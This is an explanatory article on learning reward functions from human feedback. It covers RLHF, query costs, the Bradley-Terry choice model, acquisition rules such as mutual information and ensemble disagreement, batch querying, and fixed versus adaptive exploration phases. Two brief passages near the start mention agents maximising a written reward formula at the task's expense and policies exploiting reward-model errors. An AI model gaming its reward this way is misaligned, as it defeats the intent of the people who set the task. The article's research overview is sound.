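# Active querying and fixed exploration budgets in learning reward functions from human feedback

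## Learning what people want from a limited number of answers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward is a number, and a designer usually writes the function that computes it. This works for a game with a score, but for tasks such as "clean the table" or "give a helpful answer", any formula short enough to write down leaves something out, and the agent may maximise the formula at the expense of the task. In reward learning, people instead judge examples of behaviour, and an algorithm estimates the reward function from their judgments. The most widespread form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn raw language models into assistants.

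Human judgments take time and money, so a system that learns from them needs a plan for which questions to ask, when to ask them, and when to stop. Its designers can fix the period of questioning in advance or let the plan depend on the answers as they come in.

### The loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. One of its agents was a simulated one-legged robot that had to learn backflips. At first its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, produced more or less random flailing. The software cut this behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and showed them in pairs to a person, who picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign rewards that would explain the person's choices. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm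 changed the policy to score better on the reward model, and the changed policy supplied new clips. These processes ran in parallel, so the agent never had to wait for the person.

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 human comparisons. Making them took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

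Reward learning for language models has the same parts under different names. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, the comparisons train a reward model, and the language model (now called the policy) learns to write responses that score higher. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts far enough will exploit the reward model's errors.

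Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give three reasons for not having a person grade every action: the effort would be enormous, learning would stall while the agent waited for each grade, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. Comparisons are easier, and a reward model can generalise from a few of them to a great deal of behaviour. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

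### Why answers are scarce

How long one answer takes depends on what the person has to look at. Contractors needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of robot or video-game clips. For pairs of chatbot replies, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports just under a minute per judgment, and about six minutes when evaluators also recorded their reasoning. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long responses to a deliberately hard question, roughly a hundred times as long as the clip comparisons for the same single bit of preference.

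Prices vary as much. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per human label by dividing one earlier project's crowdworker bill by its number of samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference data, gives $0.10 to $0.70. Its team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. A specialist's judgment costs more than a crowdworker's, and there are fewer specialists to ask.

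The agent's own experience is cheaper than human feedback. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run used about $25 of computing and 5,000 labels, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They expected further savings on labels to soon stop mattering for those tasks. Labels cost more when each comparison takes seven minutes, but training a large language model also costs much more than a day on one graphics card.

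Another language model can stand in for the human, which stretches the budget, but how much this helps depends on the quality of the model's answers. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off or fell. They attribute this limit to the quality of the data, since one small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all.

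### What one answer tells the learner

To learn from a choice, the algorithm needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule, known in reward learning as Boltzmann rationality. In the form given by Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, a teacher (any source of answers) prefers item i to item j with probability

P(i over j) = exp(β·U(i)) / [exp(β·U(i)) + exp(β·U(j))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[U(i) − U(j)]))

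Here U is the utility, or true reward, of an item, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. With β = 1 and a utility gap of 1, the probability of picking the better option is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With a gap of 3, it is about 95%. A teacher with β = 0 chooses at random whatever the gap, and one with β = 50 almost never picks the worse option when the gap is 1.

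Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the formula's predictions, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. The formula also multiplies β by the gap, so a single teacher's choices cannot show whether the teacher is careless with strong preferences or careful with mild ones, unless something else fixes β or the scale of the rewards.

The rule is convenient but fits people only loosely. It predicts that mistakes vanish as the gap grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button on easy cases too, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. Still, 73% is plausible. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its researchers each judged the same 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on 60%. If they shared one ranking and erred independently at a constant rate, each picked the better summary about 72% of the time. On helpfulness they agreed on 80%, which gives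 89% by the same arithmetic. But 50 pairs is a small sample, and the two may have wanted different things from a summary.

Now suppose a learner is undecided between two reward functions. In the first, an apple is worth 1 and a banana 0; in the second, the values are the other way round. The learner gives each a probability of one half, then asks a teacher with β = 1, who picks the apple. The first function predicted that answer with probability 0.73, the second with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the answer and rescales:

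P(first function | apple) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

The updated distribution is the posterior. A second "apple" raises the first function's probability to 0.88 and a third raises it to 0.95, while each "banana" cancels one "apple". If the two functions had differed only in the reward for cherries, the same answer would not have changed their probabilities. This is why many learners score candidate questions before asking one. Exact updates are practical only when the set of candidate functions is small. With neural networks, a common substitute is to train several reward models on different samples of the answers and treat their disagreement as uncertainty.

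### Rewards that stay hidden

The simplest setting for studying such problems is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it as a game of many rounds: in each round an algorithm picks one of several options, or arms, and receives a reward drawn from that arm's unknown distribution. It has to divide its rounds between exploring arms it knows little about and exploiting the one that looks best. Regret measures how well it does. If the best arm pays b on average, and the arms it actually picked have averages m₁, m₂ and so on, then after n rounds

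regret = n·b − (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees the reward from each arm it pulls. In reward learning, it doesn't. Freedman and colleagues call their version of this problem a hidden utility bandit. In their example, the agent pulls one arm and gets an apple with a utility of 8, then pulls another and gets a banana with a utility of 2, but it observes only the fruit. On the third step, it gives up a pull to ask an expert which fruit is better, and from then on it pulls the apple arm. Without asking, it could learn how often each arm yields an apple, but no number of pulls would tell it whether apples are good.

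An agent can keep learning about the world by acting, but it learns about the reward only from people's answers, so it stops learning about the reward once its last query has been answered.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, put a price on the missing information. Their agent sees a reward only if it pays a query cost c, and each payment counts towards its regret:

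expected regret = E[ Σ (b − Rₜ + c·Qₜ) ]

where Rₜ is the reward in round t and Qₜ is 1 if the agent paid to look and 0 if it did not. Their agent buys the reward itself, whereas an RLHF system buys a comparison, but in both cases an agent that never pays learns nothing about what its actions are worth. The price often stands for somebody's working hours; *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) motivates the same problem by the human labour that goes into constructing rewards.

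A reward still counts when the agent can't observe it. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who gives the rewards and then leaves the room. The agent no longer observes the rewards, but its task is the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

### Three decisions

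A learner with a limited number of answers, or its designer, must decide what to ask, whether and when to ask it, and whom to ask. Researchers tend to make one or two of these decisions adaptive, so that earlier answers guide them, and hold the rest fixed so they can study each one separately. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), for instance, draws its questions at random because it studies the choice of teacher. By contrast, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) focus on the choice of question. Their most elaborate method carefully selects which responses to compare, but asks a single simulated rater for exactly one comparison per prompt.

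| Work | What to ask | When to ask | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Adaptive: pairs on which several reward models disagree | Preset rate, falling over time | Not chosen |
| Krueger and colleagues | Always the reward of the current action | Adaptive | One source |
| *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* | Random pairs | Every step | Adaptive |
| Freedman and colleagues | Random pairs | Adaptive | Adaptive |
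| Asghari and colleagues, most elaborate method | Adaptive: guided by uncertainty about reward | Once per prompt | One simulated rater |

All five works could be called "active" learning, but a gain from choosing better pairs doesn't show whether choosing when to ask helps, or vice versa. When choosing which teacher to ask, a noisier one can occasionally be more useful, because how often people pick the worse option gives information about how much better the other option is.

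### Two designs

Freedman and colleagues' running example is a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. It does not know which types of paper are relevant to her, but it can ask professors to compare two types, at the price of a day without a recommendation. With a fixed exploration budget of 100 days, the system works like this:

- Days 1 to 100: each day, at random, it either recommends some conference or asks a professor about some pair of paper types.
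- End of day 100: it estimates what each conference publishes and how relevant each type of paper is, and works out the best conference.
- Day 101 onwards: it recommends that conference every day and asks nothing more.

Bandit theorists call this explore-then-commit. Adaptive querying, here adaptive about whether to ask, runs differently:

- Day 1: the system starts from a prior distribution over relevance scores and conference contents.
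- Every day: it weighs the expected benefit of an answer against the recommendation it would forgo, and then either asks or recommends.
- After every observation: it updates its posterior and returns to the previous step. Nobody has set a date for the last question.

Freedman and colleagues consider the fixed design the dominant practice in deployed RLHF, though the surveys they cite are from 2023 and 2024. A design that caps the number of questions can still be adaptive, since a learner limited to 700 queries can choose each one based on the previous answers.

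Work on language models also classifies methods by which version of the model wrote the responses that people compare. In offline feedback, as Asghari and colleagues define it, the starting model writes all the responses, and developers collect every label, fit the reward model once, and then train the policy. In periodic feedback, developers retrain the reward model and the policy on all the labels so far after each round (25,600 comparisons in their experiments), and the new policy writes the responses for the next round. In online feedback, each round is one small batch (64 prompts in their experiments), after which developers adjust both models slightly.

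The argument against the offline version is that it uses expensive labels on text the improved model would no longer write. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) likewise argues that exploration of the enormous space of possible responses cannot adapt when the data set is fixed. Shorter rounds help, but each one requires retraining the models from scratch, which small online updates avoid.

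Feedback can be collected online without choosing the questions adaptively. In the plain online method of Asghari and colleagues, the model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them picked at random. The questions change over time only because the model changes, and the rater is asked about every prompt, whether or not the answer is likely to matter.

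## How a learner chooses which question to ask

In the plain online method of Asghari and colleagues, the rater compares two responses picked at random from sixteen. An adaptive learner instead lists candidate queries, computes how each possible answer would change its posterior, and scores every query with an acquisition rule. The rater answers the highest-scoring query, and the process repeats. Acquisition rules differ mainly in how they define a useful answer.

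In the formulas below, w is one candidate reward function, Q is a query and q is an answer to it. P(q | Q, w) is the probability of that answer if w is the true reward function, and it is usually computed with the Bradley-Terry rule. E is an average over the posterior, or over the answers that the posterior predicts.

### Volume removal

Volume removal, long a popular rule in robotics, looks for the query whose answer should eliminate the most posterior probability:

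score(Q) = E_q E_w [ 1 − P(q | Q, w) ]

An answer that had a probability of 0.1 under a hypothesis removes 90% of that hypothesis's weight. For a yes-or-no query, the score simplifies to 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the average probability of "yes" across the posterior. The score peaks at p = 0.5, when the learner considers both answers equally likely.

However, p can be 0.5 either because half the hypotheses confidently predict "yes" and half "no", or because every hypothesis gives each answer a 50% chance. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query with two identical options attains the highest possible score. They argue that the rule works in practice only because optimisation software usually stops at a lower local maximum before it finds this useless query.

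One example is a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. At the start, every preferred speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal picks a query that cuts this range in half, such as whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. An accurate answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but a person can't tell the two speeds apart.

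### Mutual information

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the query with the largest mutual information between the answer and the reward function, also known as information gain:

score(Q) = H(q | Q) − E_w [ H(q | Q, w) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an answer that is "yes" with probability p, it equals −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The term H(q | Q) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew what the person wanted, and it is larger the closer the person is to guessing. The difference is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior.

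Take two equally likely reward hypotheses and three queries:

- **"Yes" with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other.** The average is 0.5, so the learner's uncertainty is 1 bit. The person's is 0.47 bits under either hypothesis. The query yields about 0.53 bits.
- **0.9 and 0.6.** The average is 0.75, which gives 0.81 bits. The person's uncertainty averages 0.72 bits, so only about 0.09 bits are left.
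- **0.5 and 0.5.** The learner's uncertainty is 1 bit and so is the person's. The query yields nothing.

The same subtraction fixes the plate question. Suppose that reward falls by 1 for every m/s away from the preferred speed, and that β = 1. A person who prefers 3 m/s then picks 4.9 m/s over 5.1 m/s with a probability of only 55%, but picks 2 m/s over 8 m/s with a probability of 98%. Both queries split the range at 5 m/s, and volume removal scores them equally. Their mutual information differs, at about 0.007 bits for the first query and about 0.76 bits for the second.

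In practice, the software draws M reward functions from the posterior and replaces the averages with sums over them, which costs about as much computing as volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues report that people found the resulting questions easier, both in simulated environments and with a real robot arm. They also let people answer "about equal", with a probability that depends on the smallest difference a person can perceive, δ:

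P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(option 1) · P(option 2)

With δ = 1 and two equally good options, a person answers "about equal" 46% of the time. The learner can also infer from this answer that the two rewards are close.

### Disagreement between models

With neural networks, a learner can use disagreement between several reward models in place of mutual information. Christiano and colleagues measured this disagreement on many candidate pairs and asked about the pairs where the models' predictions varied most.

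The variance can refer to two things. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmark tasks for learning from preferences, takes the variance of the predicted probabilities. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) counts votes: if a fraction v of the models prefers the first option, the score is v(1 − v). Applied to two equally weighted hypotheses, the rules give these scores:

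| Probability of "yes" under each hypothesis | Volume removal | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of probabilities | Vote split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | tie |

Counting votes has the same fault as volume removal, because a pair gets the top score even when two models lean in opposite directions by only one percentage point each. *B-Pref* also tests a rule that uses the entropy of a single model's prediction. A prediction of 0.5 may mean that the model has learned that the options are equally good or that it has learned nothing about them, and the rule cannot tell these cases apart.

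Even the variance of probabilities favors hard questions. *S-EPOA* (2024) proves, using an approximation, that if every model estimates rewards with the same amount of noise, disagreement grows as the true rewards of the two options get closer. This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest where the two rewards are equal, so a small error in reward changes the predicted probability most there. Mutual information also favors hard questions, but less strongly. When the uncertainty about the gap between the rewards is small and constant, the variance is proportional to [p(1 − p)]² and mutual information to p(1 − p). Moving p from 50% to 90% therefore cuts the variance to 13% of its peak and mutual information to 36%. Mutual information produces easier questions than volume removal does, but they aren't always easy.

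### Answers that change what the agent does

A query can yield many bits without helping the robot choose better. Suppose a robot may fetch one fruit and has two equally likely hypotheses about the fruits' values. Both hypotheses value an apple at 10, but one values a pear at 3.2 and a plum at 1, and the other swaps those two values. If the robot asks "pear or plum?" and β = 1, the person answers "pear" with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, so the query yields 0.53 bits. The robot will fetch the apple whatever the answer, so the answer adds nothing to its reward.

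If there are no apples left, the same answer affects the robot's choice. Without it, either fruit has an expected value of 2.1. The answer lets the robot pick the better fruit 90% of the time, which raises the expected value to 2.98, a gain of 0.88. Even a 0.09-bit query that bears on pears and plums would gain 0.33 here, while the 0.53-bit query gained nothing when there was an apple. The gain in expected value is called the value of information, and a learner can weigh it against the burden of asking.

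Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, built a rule around this point. In their illustration, a robot with four moves collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be the best one. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn: two queries instead of four. The rule works as follows:

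1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and compute a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in return is most uncertain, where the return G(π) is the total reward a policy expects to collect: maximise H(G(π₁) − G(π₂)).
3. Ask the query whose answer carries the most information about that difference: maximise I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); q).

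A policy's return is the sum, over all situations, of the reward in each one multiplied by how often the policy reaches it. Anything that both policies reach equally often, such as the cherry, cancels out when we subtract one return from the other, so the rule selects no queries about it. Using the difference in return also avoids questions that would only distinguish between two policies that are almost equally good.

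In one of their simulated tasks, a swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, its regret was 2.4, compared with 13.3 for a learner that maximised information about the reward function itself. Its reward model was accurate where the choice of policy depended on it, though not necessarily more accurate overall. The rule took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three, because it has to keep training candidate policies. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained this way may generalise badly. For example, the robot would have learned nothing about pears if it later moved to a kitchen where the pear was within reach.

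Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer state what the reward model is for. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions agree in the respect that matters, for instance whether they rank behaviours in the same order. The score of a query is

score(Q) = Σ_q E_{w,w′} [ P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′) ] / E_w [ P(q | Q, w) ]

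A query's score is the expected agreement, after the answer, between two reward functions drawn at random from the updated posterior. Let f, the measure of agreement, be 1 if both reward functions lead the robot to fetch the same fruit and 0 otherwise. With an apple available, every query scores 1, so none is better than another. Without an apple, the 0.9-and-0.1 query scores 0.82, the 0.9-and-0.6 query scores 0.56, and the coin flip scores 0.5, the same as before asking. Mutual information is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated posterior probability of w.

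A learner can also use the formula to choose questions about one setting that help it learn a reward for another. Ellis and colleagues had a learner ask about one model of robot arm feeding a patient, then tested the reward on a different arm. In another test, the learner asked about answers on a veterinary forum, then judged answers on a philosophy forum. Versions of their rule beat mutual information in both tests, though simulated people answered all the learner's questions. The designer has to know in advance where the system will run, which is often the hard part.

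Ellis and colleagues also describe an earlier rule, maximum regret. Under this rule, the learner looks for two probable reward functions such that acting on one when the other is true would lose the most reward. It then asks the person to compare the best behaviour under each. This requires software that can find the best behaviour for any reward function, and such software exists for few realistic tasks.

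### Near ties and the cost of sorting every pair

A designer may want a reward model that gets the preferred response right for every pair in a collection. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study this goal for reward functions that are linear in known features. After some answers, the learner has a confidence interval for the reward gap of each pair. Standard methods from the statistics of experimental design look only at the widths of these intervals and try to shrink the widest. Zhao and Jun point out that the location matters too. If the estimated gap is 3 ± 2, the interval is wide but lies wholly above zero, so the learner already knows which response is better. If the gap is 0.2 ± 0.5, it doesn't. Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest

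remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|

which is −1 for the first of these pairs and 0.3 for the second.

Methods of this kind are instance-dependent, meaning the number of labels they need depends on how hard the actual pairs are, not only on the worst case. Zhao and Jun give an example with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based only on interval widths keeps all the intervals equally narrow, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their method drops the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

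A more elaborate method works in rounds, and the main term of its label count is provably within a constant factor of the best possible. The constant is about 2.8 if no reward gap exceeds 3, and about 19 if gaps go up to 5. The confidence intervals in the proof are valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of queries, so at the end the method asks all the queries of its main rounds again and fits the final model to the new answers.

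Zhao and Jun start from the idea that near ties are the informative queries. This is partly compatible with asking easy questions. In the plate example, every hypothesis predicts a tiny gap between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, so the interval is narrow and selecting queries by remaining uncertainty would not favor this one either. The two ideas conflict when a pair's gap is small but unknown. Someone who needs every pair in the right order must collect 1/ε² labels for a pair with gap ε, but someone who needs a good policy can usually skip it, because the worse option is worse by only ε.

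### One question at a time, or many

All these rules are greedy, meaning they pick the query that is best by itself and ignore what the learner could ask afterwards. A greedy learner can therefore pass over a question that reveals little but would show which question to ask next. Planning a whole series would mean considering every answer to every query and every follow-up, and Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the best series is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. How much worse greedy choices are than the best series is unsettled. Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that greedy mutual information comes close to the best series, while Ellis and colleagues, citing later work from the same group, write that no guarantee is known.

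Greedy selection is also slow when the person has to wait for each calculation. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that generating queries one by one took between 36 and 146 seconds per query, depending on the task, while choosing ten at once took about three seconds per query. Part of the difference arose because the one-by-one method built its queries from scratch, while the batch methods picked from a prepared pool. Several people can also answer a batch in parallel.

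The ten highest-scoring queries make a poor batch, because they tend to be near copies of each other. If the learner puts the 0.53-bit query to the person twice, the two answers together yield 0.74 bits, not 1.06, even if the person's mistakes are independent. Searching for the best combination is out of the question: there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten queries from 200. Biyik and colleagues tried several shortcuts. In successive elimination, the software finds the two most similar queries, discards the one with less mutual information, and repeats until ten are left. Their best method overall uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. For two queries with scores a and b and similarity s, the probability of picking both is proportional to

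a²b² · (1 − s²)

so at equal scores a pair with similarity 0.1 is about five times as likely as one with similarity 0.9. This method came first in four of five simulated tasks, and successive elimination won the other.

Batching makes the learner less adaptive. In a batch of ten, the learner chooses the tenth query without knowing the answers to the other nine, so larger batches need more queries in total for the same accuracy. Biyik and colleagues suggest using small batches early, when each answer changes the posterior most, and larger ones later.

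### Other kinds of question

A learner can ask the person to compare reward functions instead of behaviours, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's example, Alice sets a flight-booking assistant's penalties for price and stopovers, checks that it picks the right flight from a sample list, and stops. She dislikes overnight flights but forgot to penalise them, since none of the mistakes she saw involved one. From her final reward function, the learner can infer only which flight she likes best on that list. So it offers her two reward functions that ignore stopovers, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the learner infers that avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her.

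The software again selects queries by mutual information. A query can contain more than two reward functions, and the software adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises mutual information most. Choosing five functions from a pool of 100 this way takes about 500 evaluations, whereas trying every combination would take 75 million. In simulation, this method did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries. People find it hard to compare reward functions that differ in many ways, so Mindermann and colleagues also designed queries in which the person sets the weights of a few features while the software holds the rest fixed.

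A robot can also choose the form of the answer. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) describes a robot arm that has to avoid damaging things on a table. The robot first picks the situations in which feedback matters most, then one of six feedback formats, including approving an action, ranking two actions, and correcting the robot as it moves. To choose a format, it weighs the information gain against the effort required and accounts for the probability that the person will respond. A correction takes more effort than a yes or no, but it also shows the robot which action to take instead. It can mislead the robot, which treats every other action as unacceptable, including some that the person would have accepted. The method assumes that people's answers are accurate, so it doesn't account for questions that are hard to answer reliably, which mutual information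 is meant to handle.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

How well each rule works depends on the quality of the posterior. Training an ensemble of separate reward models would take too much compute with language models, so the ensemble's members share most of the network. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model with frozen parameters turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a set of small networks, called heads, each convert that list into a reward. The mean of these rewards is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. This is one form of epistemic neural network, which is designed to represent uncertainty due to a lack of data rather than randomness in people's choices. Asghari and colleagues also attach an ensemble of small heads to a language model, which has nine billion parameters. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) got its best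 results from double Thompson sampling, which draws a reward function from the posterior, selects the response with the highest reward under that function, and then draws again to select the other response in the pair.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep an explicit posterior by reducing the number of dimensions it covers. Their method, Preference EKF, first trains the reward network briefly on a few labelled pairs and records how its parameters move. It extracts 200 directions from that record and then lets the parameters vary only along them. A bell-shaped distribution over 200 numbers is easy to store, and an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, updates it after each answer without reprocessing earlier ones. The learner can then draw 100 reward networks from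 the distribution and compute mutual information.

With 60 simulated answers per task, Preference EKF predicted preferences as well as or better than four other methods and trained about five times faster than an ensemble. Zhou and Biyik also compared mutual information, disagreement and entropy as acquisition rules. Only mutual information did at least as well as random queries with all five ways of representing uncertainty. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik leave open whether the approach would work for reward models the size of a language model. The method's bell-shaped distribution also has a single peak, so it suits one person's preferences better than those of a group that disagrees.

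A better formula for choosing questions doesn't help if the learner's uncertainty estimate is wrong. Suppose five reward models trained on the same data all predict "yes" with probability 0.9, while the person would nearly always say "no". Their disagreement and the estimated mutual information are both zero, so the learner never asks the question that would expose the error. Real ensembles seem to have this problem to a degree. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) examined a five-member ensemble on 37,614 pairs of responses. The average variance was 0.0100 where the ensemble picked the wrong response, according to a synthetic judge, and 0.0057 where it picked the right one. Disagreement therefore does indicate errors, but only weakly. These variances correspond to typical spreads of about 10 and 7.5 percentage points, and only 9% of pairs had a variance above 0.02.

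A learner can also make the opposite error and waste queries on differences between models that have nothing to do with what people want. Christiano and colleagues called their disagreement rule a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive when the starting language model is strong.

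A learner's posterior can also be wrong before it asks its first query. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that first watches a person demonstrate how to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup well away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to other people. A learner that takes the demonstrations at face value becomes confident that closeness to people hardly matters, and it uses its early queries to correct that belief. Merker and colleagues use an existing method to detect which features the person neglected, then edit the distribution the robot starts from. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about distance to people, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple, have a weight near zero. It then selects queries about distance to people using the same mutual information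 formula.

The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about, so that they attend to it when comparing the two movements. In simulation, the corrected starting point improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when queries were few. In a user study, the correction and the explanation each helped, and using them together helped more. Both depend on a correct diagnosis. If the robot classifies a feature that matters as irrelevant, it starts out nearly certain that the feature's weight is zero. Questions about that feature then score low on mutual information, so the robot is unlikely to ask them.

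## When to stop asking: fixed phases, stopping rules and the cost of a question

An acquisition rule ranks the questions a learner could ask, but even the top-ranked question may not be worth a person's time. A designer can decide in advance when the learner stops asking by fixing how long it explores. The drawback of a fixed length is easiest to see in an ordinary bandit, where the agent sees the reward of each action it takes without having to ask a person.

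### A fixed phase in numbers

In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) consider a company choosing between two website layouts. Suppose the company expects 10,000 visitors, profit per visitor has a standard deviation of 1, and one layout earns 0.2 more per visitor on average. The company shows each layout to n visitors and then shows the one with the higher average profit to everyone else.

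An average over n visitors has a variance of 1/n. The difference between the two averages therefore has a mean equal to the true gap, Δ, and a variance of 2/n. The company commits to the wrong layout if this difference comes out with the wrong sign, which happens with probability

P(wrong) = Φ(−Δ·√(n/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A longer trial makes a mistake less likely but shows the worse layout to more people. With T visitors in total,

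regret = Δ·n + Δ·(T − 2n)·P(wrong)

To find a reasonable n by hand, replace P(wrong) with the upper bound exp(−nΔ²/4) and T − 2n with T. The sum is then smallest at

n = (4/Δ²)·ln(TΔ²/4)

With Δ = 0.2 and T = 10,000, this gives 100·ln(100), or about 460 visitors per layout. The standard deviation of the difference is √(2/460) ≈ 0.066, so a gap of 0.2 is 3.03 standard deviations from zero, and the company picks the wrong layout about 0.1% of the time. Its regret is about 94, nearly all from showing the worse layout during the trial. The rule is slightly too cautious. A sharper formula from Garivier and colleagues gives a best length of 283 visitors per layout, which raises the error rate to 0.9% but lowers the regret to 73.

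Now suppose the true gap is 0.05. With the same 460 visitors per layout, the gap is only 0.76 standard deviations from zero, so the company picks the wrong layout about 22% of the time and shows it to the remaining 9,080 visitors. The regret is about 125. A small gap makes mistakes more likely but also less harmful, and even the best fixed length for this gap (about 1,160 visitors per layout) has a regret of 102. But the regret from a wrong choice that is never revisited grows with every further visitor. Over a million visitors, the trial with 460 per layout has a regret of about 11,200, compared with about 430 for a trial with about 7,100 per layout.

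The company can't choose the right trial length without knowing the gap Δ, which the trial is supposed to measure. A fixed trial needs about 4·ln(T)/Δ² visitors per layout to keep regret growing only logarithmically with T, so a trial set to any fixed multiple of ln(T) will be too short for some gaps.

### Letting the data end the phase

The company can instead alternate the layouts and check after each pair of visitors whether it has seen enough. If it knows that the gap is 0.2 but not which layout is better, it can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a statistical test from the 1940s with no preset sample size. In the version used by Garivier and colleagues, the trial ends after n pairs if

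n·|difference between the averages| ≥ ln(TΔ²)/Δ

Here the right-hand side is about 30, so the trial ends when one layout's total profit is 30 ahead. The lead grows by an average of 0.2 per pair, so the trial takes about 150 pairs and its regret is about 35, less than half that of the best fixed trial. Regret is lower because the company can stop early in lucky runs, when the lead builds quickly, while a fixed trial must always be long enough for the unlucky ones.

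If the company doesn't know the gap, it can end the trial when

|difference between the averages| > √(4·ln(T/2n)/n)

The threshold falls as the trial goes on. A steady difference of 0.2 ends the trial after about 290 pairs, and one of 0.05 ends it after about 1,700, so the company no longer has to guess the difference beforehand.

Either way, the company still commits for good. A fully sequential strategy doesn't. The best-known family, upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, always picks the option with the highest value that is still plausible given the data. It mostly picks the leader but goes back to the other option now and then. Garivier and colleagues worked out the lowest regret that each kind of strategy can achieve over long horizons. It approaches C·ln(T)/Δ, with these values of C:

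| | Length fixed in advance | Data decide when to commit | Fully sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | No fixed length works | 4 | 2 |

Even a well-tuned two-phase strategy therefore has twice the regret of the best fully sequential one.

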